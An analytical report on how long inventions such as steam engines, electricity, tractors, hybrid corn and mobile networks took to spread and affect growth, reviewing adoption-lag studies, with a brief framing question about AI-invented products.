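# Historical lags between invention and economic impact, and whether AI-generated inventions would face them

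## What counts as invention, adoption and impact

The lag between invention and economic impact is the time from the first working version of a technology to a measurable change in output, trade or health. It lasted years or decades in most of the well-studied cases, including steam power, factory electricity, computers, penicillin, synthetic ammonia (the basis of nitrogen fertiliser) and container shipping. Economic historians have mostly studied these delays one technology at a time, while growth economists have looked for common patterns. The subject has a new use now that AI systems take part in research, because nobody yet knows whether a drug or an industrial process that such a system finds would reach its users any sooner than one that a chemist finds.

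Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* and found no agreed quantitative definition of invention, market introduction or widespread use. Two estimates of the lag for the same technology can therefore differ by decades because they use different definitions, even if both are correct.

### Five dates

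This report distinguishes five dates in a technology's history. The working invention is the first version that its makers show to work, however expensive it is. The first commercial product is the first version that someone can buy. First adoption is when a given country or industry starts to use the technology, and the adoption lag is the time from working invention to first adoption. Majority use comes when more than half of the eventual users have the technology. They may still use it lightly, as on a farm that owns a tractor but does most of its work with horses, so economists treat intensity of use (how much people use a technology once it has arrived) separately. The measurable effect is a change in productivity, trade, mortality or some other outcome, and the impact lag is the time from working invention to measurable effect. The effect can come before majority use if the early users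 are large.

Solar power shows why lags should be measured from a working version of an invention rather than from the idea. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, but Bell Laboratories made the first silicon cell fit for practical use only in 1954. Gross and colleagues measure from the laboratory test of a prototype in 1954 and find that the first commercial units feeding the German grid came 37 years later. Measuring from the selenium work would give a lag of well over a century, most of it before anyone had a device to sell or improve.

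The end of the period is harder to define. Some writers on energy place it at the point when a new source supplies 1 per cent of the world's primary energy. Others place it at 10 per cent of the eventual market, or at a quarter of world supply. Gross and colleagues use the year in which the number of products in use first reaches 20 per cent of its peak, but say that 15 or even 50 per cent would have been as defensible.

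The car shows how much these choices affect the measured lag. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1885 and its widespread use in the United States to 1954, 69 years later. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) compared 30 American product markets to find when sales take off after a slow start. It dates the first commercial cars to 1890 and the end of the slow period to 1908. By Gross and colleagues' dates, the car first came to market only in 1908.

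| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial cars, 1890 | Sales take off, 1909 | 19 |
| Working invention, 1885 | Sales take off, 1909 | 24 |
| Market introduction, 1908 | 20 per cent of peak use, 1954 | 46 |
| Working invention, 1885 | 20 per cent of peak use, 1954 | 69 |

All four rows describe the same machine in the same country. The 1954 date for "widespread use" moves later with every further year of growth in the number of cars, because Gross and colleagues take the latest count as the peak for a product that is still gaining users.

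Measuring the lag from the first sale also leaves out much of it. Across the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues dated, the median time from invention to market introduction was 18 years, as was the median time from market introduction to widespread use, so roughly half of the lag came before the first sale.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of a technology's eventual users who have adopted it usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It stays nearly flat for years, rises steeply, and flattens again as the last users adopt. Personal computers started slowly, as is typical. From 1974, when the first commercial machines appeared, to 1981, annual sales averaged less than 2 per cent of their later peak, according to Bayus and colleagues. In 1982 sales rose to more than 3 million, nearly four times the previous year's total.

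The simplest explanation treats adoption like an infection. People take up a technology after they learn about it from someone who has it, so the number of new users depends both on how many people can pass the word on and on how many have yet to hear it. If s is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, then

growth in s per year = b × s × (1 − s)

where b stands for how readily the news spreads. Take b as 0.5. When 1 per cent have adopted, the share grows by about half a percentage point a year; at 50 per cent it grows by 12.5 points, and at 95 per cent by 2.4. Nothing about the technology has changed along the way. Marketing scholars have built on the same idea. Everett Rogers, in 1962, sorted adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards, with the innovators and early adopters making up about 15 per cent. Frank Bass, in 1969, wrote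 an equation in which the chance of a first purchase rises in a straight line with the number of previous buyers.

A rival account, the probit model, also produces an S-curve, but without assuming that any firm is unaware of the new technology. Firms differ in size, skills and aims, so a new machine becomes profitable for some well before others. As its price falls or its performance improves, it becomes profitable for the large group in the middle, and then for the stragglers.

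The difference between these accounts matters considerably for the study of delay. Better information would speed up adoption that spreads like an infection, but it would not hurry a mill owner who has done the sums and is right to wait. Since both processes produce much the same curve, historians cannot tell from its shape which was at work, and have to examine what the new method cost particular users in particular years.

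### General-purpose technologies

A few technologies change how almost everything else is made or done, and economists call these general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a paper they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. They say such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving for a long time, and makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. Their argument rests mainly on the last property. A microchip does very little by itself, so its buyers have to come up with their own inventions that use it, and each improvement in the chip raises the return on that work. A general-purpose technology therefore arrives incomplete, and some delay is inevitable because much of the inventing is left to its users.

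Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw drew up the most careful set of criteria in 1998. As David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list them, the technology must have:

- wide scope for improvement and elaboration
- applicability across a broad range of uses
- potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes
- strong complementarities with existing or potential new technologies

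The two middle items sound alike, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) quotes a clearer wording from the same three economists, in which the technology comes to be "widely used" and "to have many uses". Electricity has both properties. Railways were widely used, since most industries shipped goods by them, but they had a single use.

Critics complain that the class has no clear boundary. David and Wright worried that the concept was getting out of hand because the proposed lists were so long, running from the waterwheel to lasers and flexible manufacturing. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations* by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, asked why ships and printing presses were included and the screw was not, when almost any mechanical device needs screws. The three economists replied in a later review of the field, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application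 and Controversy*, which lists six characteristics instead of four. One of the new ones is that the technology must have no close substitutes. They argue that this excludes screws, because other fasteners can do the work. They accept that borderline cases will remain, as they do between a monopoly and a market with a few sellers. This seems a fair reply for their purpose, which is to build models of growth, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants a definite list.

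They also concede that such a technology has no single starting date. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but had gradually become one by 1990. Any comparison of lags therefore depends on the starting dates chosen. Crafts puts the wait for the main boost to productivity at about 80 years for steam and about 40 for electricity, which makes electricity look twice as fast. But he counts steam from James Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769, and electricity from the first commercial generating stations. Thomas Newcomen's cruder engines had been pumping water out of mines for half a century before Watt, and a practical dynamo existed by 1867, some fifteen years before those stations opened. Counting from these earlier working inventions lengthens both lags, but steam's by more.

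Steam, electricity and computers meet the criteria on almost any reading. Penicillin does not, because its only use is treating bacterial infection. Synthetic ammonia also has too few uses, mainly fertiliser and explosives, although Nathan Rosenberg has argued that chemical engineering, the discipline behind ammonia plants, qualifies. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists chemical engineering as an example, along with steam engines and the internet. The shipping container is the most borderline case. Bekar and colleagues offer a looser definition that requires only wide use and includes railways and sailing ships. However, the container's case is weakened because shippers could always load crates and sacks one by one instead, at a higher price.

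These narrower cases are still informative, and in some ways easier to interpret, because each has a direct outcome, such as deaths from infection or the cost of moving a tonne of cargo, and fewer other changes obscure the effect. If a product with one obvious use still took many years to have an impact, the need to reorganise a whole economy cannot be the only source of delay. The narrower cases may also be the better guide to what AI systems invent. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) judges AI itself to be a likely general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. But a drug or catalyst invented by AI is a single product, and in this respect it has more in common with penicillin than with steam power.

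### Growth accounting and total factor productivity

For steam, electricity and computers, the outcome that economists usually examine is total factor productivity, or TFP: the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not account for. They start from a production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in which Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of TFP. Turned into growth rates, it gives

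ΔA/A = ΔY/Y − s_K × ΔK/K − s_L × ΔL/L

Here ΔY/Y is the growth rate of output, and likewise for the other letters. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Income shares serve as weights because in competitive markets an input earns roughly what it adds to output.

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and that capital receives 30 per cent of income. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better technology, better organisation and economies of scale, as well as any errors in the other figures.

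A technology can be in use all over a country and still add little to its economic growth, partly because its contribution depends on the saving per unit and the number of units in use, relative to GDP. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam, Britain's main source of industrial power, fell by half, from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Crafts multiplies the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in place and gets £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. The contribution was even smaller in 1830, when steam had drawn level with water as a source of power but steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock.

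Another reason is that when a firm raises output by buying machines that earn an ordinary return, statisticians attribute the gain to capital, and TFP does not change. Crafts therefore counts growth from installing more steam engines separately from growth from cheaper steam power. As he points out, his method measures how much growth came through a technology, but not how much slower growth would have been without it, since investors would have put their money into something else.

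Firms often pay for training and reorganisation years before they see a return, and national accounts leave out most of this intangible investment. This is one proposed explanation for Robert Solow's observation that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Several technologies may also overlap, with one maturing while another still uses more resources than it returns. In the simulations that Bekar and colleagues describe, changes in measured TFP do not closely follow changes in technology, because the effects of different technologies tend to cancel out. The simulations show only that this can happen, but that possibility makes a flat TFP series weak evidence that a new technology is having no effect.

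TFP is the wrong measure of impact for some inventions. A patient who survives an infection adds nothing to output on the day of recovery, so penicillin's effect has to be measured in death rates. For the shipping container, the natural measures are trade and the cost of freight.

### Causes of delay

Several things can delay these effects after an invention works. The first versions may cost more than the old method. A process that succeeds in a laboratory may need years of engineering before a factory can run it reliably in quantity, a stage called scale-up. A technology may lack customers or a complement, which is something else it needs before it is profitable, such as a power grid or a suitable seed variety. Installed plant, the buildings and machines a firm has already paid for, may still work well enough that replacing it would lose money. Competitors may have to settle on a standard,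 and employers may have to reach terms with their workers. Skills take time to learn, and reorganisation takes time to bring benefits and longer to appear in statistics. Incumbents may oppose the technology, or regulators may restrict it. Some of this delay is informational, because people do not yet know what works or how to do it. Some is physical, because things take time to build, wear out or grow, and some is social, because people have to consent, bargain or legislate. Many delays combine all three. More research, whether by people or AI, directly affects only the informational part.

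## How long technologies have taken to spread

On average, a country starts to use a major technology about 45 years after it was invented. This estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. Two later studies used much the same method on more technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, added mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three studies share most of their data as well as their method, so their close agreement is weaker confirmation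 than it looks.

The lags also vary widely around the averages. In Comin and Mestieri's results, a tenth of the lags are 8 years or less and a tenth are 82 years or more. Most of the countries are poor, and advanced economies make up only 23 per cent of the country-technology pairs in the data that Fink and colleagues used. The average therefore mainly measures how long inventions take to reach the rest of the world. The United States and Britain, where most of the technologies originated, adopted them much faster than other countries.

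### How the model infers an arrival date

Few countries recorded the year in which their first telephone or tractor arrived, but many recorded each year how many telephones they had or how much electricity they generated. A draft of Comin and Hobijn (2008), which gives the average lag as 47 years, explains how to estimate a starting date from such figures.

They treat a technology as a series of versions, each somewhat more productive than the one before. A country gets the first version some years after its invention and the later versions with the same delay. While only a few versions are in use, each new one makes a large difference, but the twentieth adds little to the first nineteen. Use of the technology therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly, and the degree of slowing shows how long the country has had it. Leaving out an adjustment for wages, their equation is

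ln(use) = a + ln(income) + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

where t is the year, T is the year of arrival, a is the country's general level of use and b is a steady trend. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

Only the last term depends on T, and it adds c / (t − T) to the yearly growth rate of use. If c is 1, it adds 10 percentage points ten years after arrival and 2 percentage points fifty years after. Suppose that in 1950 it adds 10 percentage points to the growth of car use in one country and 2 in another. Cars must then have reached the first country in 1940 and the second in 1900, which are lags of 55 and 15 years from 1885, the dataset's invention date for the car.

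To separate this term from the steady trend, Comin and Hobijn first fit the equation to American data, which they consider the most reliable. This gives them b and c, which they assume are the same in every country. They then fit a and T for each of the other countries.

For merchant steamships and motor ships, for example, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counted from an American patent of 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Japan used such ships more heavily than Argentina did, but that affects only a. Japan's curve was also steeper, which in the model means a later start.

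The method needs data from the steep early part of the curve, which are often missing. In the 2008 draft, almost a third of the 1,278 country and technology pairs had an estimated arrival date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some records were too noisy or started too late, and in some African countries decolonisation or civil war had disrupted the series. Comin and Hobijn discarded these cases. Fink and colleagues applied similar tests and kept 57 per cent of their pairs.

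Some doubtful estimates pass the tests. In Comin and Mestieri's results, a tenth of the countries had modern postal services at least five years before 1840, the study's date for their invention. Fink and colleagues find that, from the median country upwards, the lag is 69 years for tractors, which they date to 1892, and 51 years for fertiliser, which they date to 1910. Both lags end in 1961, which is more likely to be the year many countries' farm statistics begin than the year dozens of them adopted both technologies, so the true lags are probably shorter. An estimated lag for one technology in one country is therefore not very reliable, and even the averages depend on the quality of the records.

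### Older and newer technologies

The length of the lag depends more on the type of technology than on the country it reaches. In Fink and colleagues' data, considered separately, differences between technologies explain 58 per cent of the variation in lags and differences between countries explain 28 per cent. The table gives average lags from Comin and Mestieri's 2017 study and the 2026 study.

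| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag, 2017 study (years) | Mean lag, 2026 study (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 130 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 119 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 51 |
| Steel (Bessemer and open hearth) | 1855 | 68 | 66 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
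| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 65 |
| Steel (electric arc furnace) | 1907 | 48 | 48 |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 43 | 48 |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 (2017 study), 1924 (2026 study) | 29 | 37 |
| Steel (oxygen furnace) | 1950 | 13 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | – | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
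| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally reached countries sooner after their invention. In the 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. The lag shrank at almost the same pace before and after 1950, so the trend started well before the internet or post-war globalisation. Comin and Hobijn add that it cannot continue forever.

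It is less clear how much lags have shortened. Fink and colleagues say lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not fit their own estimates, because the only two technologies in their data from this century, 3G and 4G, had average lags of 7 and 2 years.

Those two lags are also short partly because of how the study dates the inventions. It counts 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launch, but cars from the first vehicle with an internal combustion engine and mobile phones from the first call. Counting from launch leaves out the years before the first sale, which made up about half of the lag in Gross and colleagues' data. The choice of date can also matter for older products. The 2026 study dates the invention of synthetic fibre seven years earlier than the 2017 study does, and gives it a lag eight years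 longer.

The choice of technologies also favours short lags among recent inventions. Comin and Mestieri selected technologies that rich and poor countries had both adopted widely, which excludes failures. A slow-spreading invention from 1800 had two centuries to qualify, while one from 1970 had only a few decades. Solar power would probably not have qualified for the 2010 study, whose data end in 2003, because its average lag of 56 years from 1954 means it reached the typical country only around 2010. Fink and colleagues have since included it, and its lag is longer than that of the car, which is almost seventy years older.

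Comparing technologies within one industry, steel, avoids some of these problems. The average lag was 66 to 68 years for the processes of the 1850s, 48 years for the electric arc furnace, and 13 or 14 years for the oxygen furnace. All three are heavy equipment, with usable estimates for a similar number of countries (35 to 46). This is good evidence that lags shortened, and that the trend is not only due to phones and computers replacing ships and railways in the data. But solar power and electric cars show that a recent invention can still take decades to arrive.

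### Arrival and depth of use

In the equation above, the level a reflects how intensively a country uses a technology, after allowing for its income. Comin and Mestieri measured this relative to the average of 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western. They estimated that average intensity in the other countries was 47 per cent of the Western level.

Over time, new technologies began to reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries used them less and less by comparison. For a technology invented in 1820, the trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply a lag between invention and arrival of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 15 years. Over the same range of invention dates, intensity of use outside the West falls from about 55 per cent of the Western level to about 25 per cent.

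Average income per head in Western countries also rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of growth, the income gap grew by a factor of 2.9 over this period, compared with 3.9 in reality. In the model, the slow arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth.

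These results are the best reason not to treat a shorter adoption lag as a shorter impact lag, because adoption lags fell fastest in the countries whose incomes were falling further behind. However, Comin and Mestieri do not explain why intensity of use was low. Their measure combines everything that limits use, such as a lack of roads for cars, scarce credit or political opposition. Until we know which of these mattered, the explanation for twentieth-century incomes is incomplete.

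Fink and colleagues report that the divergence has reversed for technologies invented after 1990. For earlier inventions, they too find that intensity of use in developing countries fell relative to advanced economies, by about 0.3 per cent for each later year of invention. For inventions after 1990, it rose by 1.2 per cent for each later year. They put developing countries' use of 2G networks at 110 per cent of the level in advanced economies, 3G at 98 per cent and 4G at 135 per cent.

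This is thin evidence for a general reversal, because those three generations of mobile network are the only post-1990 technologies in the data. For each, the study measures the share of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Rich countries soon cover almost everyone, after which their coverage can barely rise, so the gap was likely to close as poorer countries built masts. The study counts computers and internet users more directly, and its intensity estimates for these are only about 50 and 44 per cent of the advanced level. Coverage has spread quickly to poor countries, but the study has not shown that they use recent technologies as heavily as rich ones do.

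### Spread within the United States

Technologies can also spread slowly inside the country that invents them. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched patents, job advertisements and company earnings calls for phrases linked to new technologies. They found that 56 per cent of the technologies with the largest economic impact came from two places, Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities in the north-east. Employers elsewhere began to hire people to work with a technology as it matured, but Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, in the working-paper version, estimated that this hiring took around 50 years to spread across the United States. That figure must be partly a projection, since large collections of online job advertisements do not go back nearly so far. It also tracks jobs rather than use, and a region can use software for years without employing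 anyone to develop it.

Hybrid corn gives a closer view of why places differ. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of maize, and it yields more than the traditional open-pollinated varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of maize land planted with hybrids in each American state, and in smaller crop-reporting districts, and fitted the curve

share = K / (1 + e^−(r + bt))

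K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope b sets how fast an area approaches its ceiling, and r sets when the rise begins. When K is 100 per cent, this is the curve from the infection equation in the previous section. An area takes about 4.4 / b years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, or about 4.4 years if b is 1 and 11 years if b is 0.4. With these three numbers for each area, Griliches could ask separately why some areas started later, why some moved more slowly and why some stopped short of full adoption.

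Some regions started late mainly because suitable seed was not yet available. A hybrid bred for Iowa did not suit Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each growing region, and seed companies then had to set up there. According to Griliches, they went first to the areas where they could expect the most profit, which depended on how much maize local farmers grew and the cost of breeding and selling seed there. Iowa's farmers took up hybrids about a decade before Alabama's, and for much of that time Alabama's farmers had no suitable seed to buy.

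Griliches attributed much of the difference in how quickly hybrids spread once seed was available, and in the final share they reached, to how much farmers gained by switching. In a retrospective, he wrote that the major forces behind their spread were their rising yields relative to the old varieties and their falling price.

This account fits the probit model, in which users adopt a technology once it is profitable for them, but it does not rule out the spread of information as an explanation. The areas with the largest gains also grew a lot of maize, so farmers there had more neighbours whose fields they could inspect. Griliches (1960) found an S-shaped curve in almost every area, and for combines, balers and other farm machines, but that shape fits both explanations. The stronger evidence for the probit model is that the speed of adoption varied with profit across areas, although Griliches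 claimed that profit explained only part of these differences.

More research could have shortened part of the delay. Farmers in Alabama were waiting partly for someone to breed a suitable hybrid, and faster breeding would have made one available sooner.

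## Early versions that cost more than the old method: steam engines and tractors

The simplest cause of delay is that the first working version of an invention is worse value than the old method. Potential users know about it and could buy it, but they wait because switching would lose them money. Some wait even after switching would be profitable, because they expect a better or cheaper machine soon.

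A user who buys a machine this year instead of next gains a year's savings, S. In return, the user gives up a year's interest on the price, r × P, and misses any fall in the price, D. Ignoring wear, it is better to wait as long as

S < r × P + D

Suppose a machine costs £1,000 and saves £120 a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the price is steady, waiting a year saves £50 of interest but forgoes the £120, so the user should buy now. If the price will fall to £900 next year, waiting saves £150 and is the better choice.

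Explaining why a technology spread slowly therefore starts with whether adopting it would have been profitable for the people who held back. If it was unprofitable, that explains their delay, though not why the machine improved so slowly. Otherwise, something else stopped them, such as ignorance, lack of credit or opposition.

### Steam engines and waterwheels

In Thomas Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and a jet of cold water condensed it, so air pressure pushed the piston down. The water also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. The engine burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower per hour. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, explains that it made sense only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free, and at tin and copper mines, where drainage was worth the expense.

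James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, cut coal use to about 12.5 lb by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot. Even so, steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830. The table gives figures that Crafts collected from earlier historians. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 cost, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

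| Year | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | £20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.4 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | £8.0 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | £4.0 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

Water power in Britain more than tripled between 1760 and 1870, so industry was still adding waterwheels long after Watt's patent. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) says that water remained cheaper for most users for a very long time. It also cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in total horsepower in the 1860s.

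The benefit of steam also depended on the size of the factory. Atack, Bateman and Margo, in *Steam Power, Establishment Size, and Labor Productivity Growth*, used records of individual American factories from 1850 to 1880. They found that large factories were much more likely than small ones to use steam, and that steam raised output per worker more in large factories. This fits the probit model, in which a machine becomes profitable for some firms before others.

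However, some American mills kept using water power because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels and could not recover the money. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that new mills accounted for most of the adoption of steam, while few existing water mills switched. Many small new mills also opened with water power and then faced the same barrier to switching. An owner with a working waterwheel may have been right to keep it, but an earlier version of the paper estimated that these barriers, combined with the high fixed costs of steam, slowed adoption more than was good for the economy as a whole. Existing equipment therefore caused some of the American delay, and it mattered even more for factory electricity.

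### Why high-pressure steam took so long

The cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s. The large savings came later, from high-pressure engines, which burned about 5 lb of coal per horsepower-hour in the mid-nineteenth century and about 2 lb in the early twentieth, when pressures were even higher.

High pressure saves fuel mainly because steam can do more work as it expands. The engine admits steam for only part of the stroke, then shuts the valve and lets the steam push the piston the rest of the way. Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* describes the high-pressure engines that Richard Trevithick built around 1800, which had no condenser and did not shut off the steam early. They were compact and cheap to install, but despite their higher pressure they burned about 25 per cent more coal than Watt's.

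Cornish engineers combined high pressure with expansion in the early nineteenth century. Coal was very expensive in Cornwall, so a tin mine had more to gain from saving fuel than a Lancashire cotton mill did. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) reports that people widely discussed the Cornish engine's fuel economy from the start, yet Lancashire went on using Watt's low-pressure design. The mill owners therefore probably knew about the fuel savings and delayed for other reasons.

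Reliable high-pressure steam engines required large improvements in boiler design and manufacture. According to Crafts, these engines made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. The highest pressure used in textile mills rose from 60 lb per square inch in 1850 to 200 lb in 1900.

Crafts also partly credits science. After about 1850, the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into it. But Nuvolari points out that the main gains in fuel economy in the first half of the century came before there was a settled theory of how the engine worked. The lack of a theory therefore cannot have prevented the invention, although it may have delayed improvements. Better boilers are the stronger explanation, because mill owners could not use high pressure economically without them.

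Steamships show the effect of fuel economy most directly, because they have to carry their own coal. Coal takes up room that could hold paying cargo, and longer voyages need more of it. Early nineteenth-century marine engines burned 10 lb of coal per horsepower per hour. One steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but commercial steamships became common only after coal use had halved, in the early 1850s. It had halved again by 1870, when the longest economic voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, steamships could profitably sail from Britain to California and the Far East. Cheap, high-quality steel also helped by making hulls lighter. Shipowners kept sailing ships on long routes for decades after steamships had proved themselves on short ones, and for most of that time sail was the better choice for those routes.

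### When steam affected British growth

In the working-paper version of his study, Crafts estimated that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in Britain between 1850 and 1870.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
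| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Each figure combines the growth from installing more steam equipment with the growth from steam power becoming cheaper. Crafts measures the second part using the social saving, the extra cost of producing the same output with the older version of a technology. For stationary engines from 1870 to 1910, this is the 1.84 per cent of GDP given in the first section, which added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. The extra engines added another 0.09 points, which gives the 0.14 in the table. The social saving is an upper limit on the gain from cheaper steam power, because industry would have bought less power if it had stayed at its 1870 price.

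The number of engines matters more in this calculation than how fast they improved. Allowing for inflation, the cost of steam power fell by 2.8 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800, compared with 1.7 per cent a year from 1870 to 1910. But Britain had so few engines in 1800 that cheaper steam power added only 0.005 percentage points a year to growth in the earlier period, about a tenth of what it added in the later one.

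Crafts's working paper gives the 80-year lag mentioned earlier, but the abstract of his published article puts the peak of steam's impact about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures seem to describe the start and end of the same period of fastest growth from steam, which ran from about 1850, 80 years after Watt's patent, to about 1870, a hundred years after it.

The boom was also mostly due to railways. The contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870, so factory steam power took even longer than either figure to reach its full effect.

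Bottomley disputes the horsepower figures behind these estimates. They rely partly on the Factory Returns, which government inspectors compiled and which covered only textile mills until 1860. The broader 1870 return still left out up to half of British manufacturing by employment, and it contains obvious errors. It lists 15 metal foundries in the county of Suffolk with a total of 47 steam horsepower, but four in Ipswich, a town in that county, with 234. Bottomley made his own list of engines in Suffolk and found far more steam power than earlier estimates had. He also found industrial jobs there that only steam could do, though some needed little power.

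These are serious objections to the size of Crafts's estimates, since doubling the horsepower doubles the social saving, but they cast less doubt on his dates. Bottomley accepts that the count of engines for 1800 is much more reliable, so any missing engines would mainly raise steam's contribution after 1800. His criticism also does not affect the evidence that steam remained expensive until the 1840s. But firms that could not use water or wind had no reason to wait for cheaper steam, and historians may have underestimated how many of them there were.

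### Tractors and horses

American farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. The tractor's slow spread puzzled economists because its inflation-adjusted price was about as low in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet adoption sped up only after 1940. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

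Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, a typical farmer chooses the most profitable combination of land, labour, horse power and tractor power each year. The farmer knows all the prices, can borrow freely and can rent any amount of each input, so a small farm does not need to buy a whole tractor. If such a model can reproduce the slow spread of tractors, the slow spread alone is not evidence that anything was holding farmers back.

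The yearly cost of a tractor in the model is its running costs plus

price now − resale price next year / (1 + r)

If new tractors are expected to improve, this year's model will resell for less next year, which raises the cost of using a tractor now. D in the formula above represents the same reason for waiting.

Manuelli and Seshadri measured how much tractors improved by comparing the prices of 1,345 model-year combinations from 1920 to 1955 with the tractors' features, such as horsepower, weight, gears and rubber tyres. Over the period, the average tractor's quality more than doubled while its price hardly changed, and the cost of a given amount of quality fell by about a third.

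Wages were the other main influence. Farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need more labour than tractors for the same work, so low wages in the 1930s favoured horses and higher wages in the 1940s favoured tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the two are close substitutes, with farmers raising their use of tractors relative to horses by about 5.5 per cent when tractor power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to horse power.

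Given actual prices and wages, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shaped rise. It also matches the fall in farm employment, with a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and actual figures, but it predicts too fast a decline in horses after 1940. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 per cent fewer tractors than there were in the late 1950s. If quality is held at its 1910 level, its predictions are far too low in every decade.

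The fit is less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the value of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity each year so that the model matched total farm output. They also estimated how easily farmers could replace horses with tractors from the same history they wanted to explain. Only the path between the two end years tests the model, and that path depends heavily on the estimate. If tractors are made a much poorer substitute for horses, the model predicts far too few of them. Manuelli and Seshadri have shown that rational farmers could have adopted tractors this slowly, but they haven't ruled out that limited credit or ignorance played a part.

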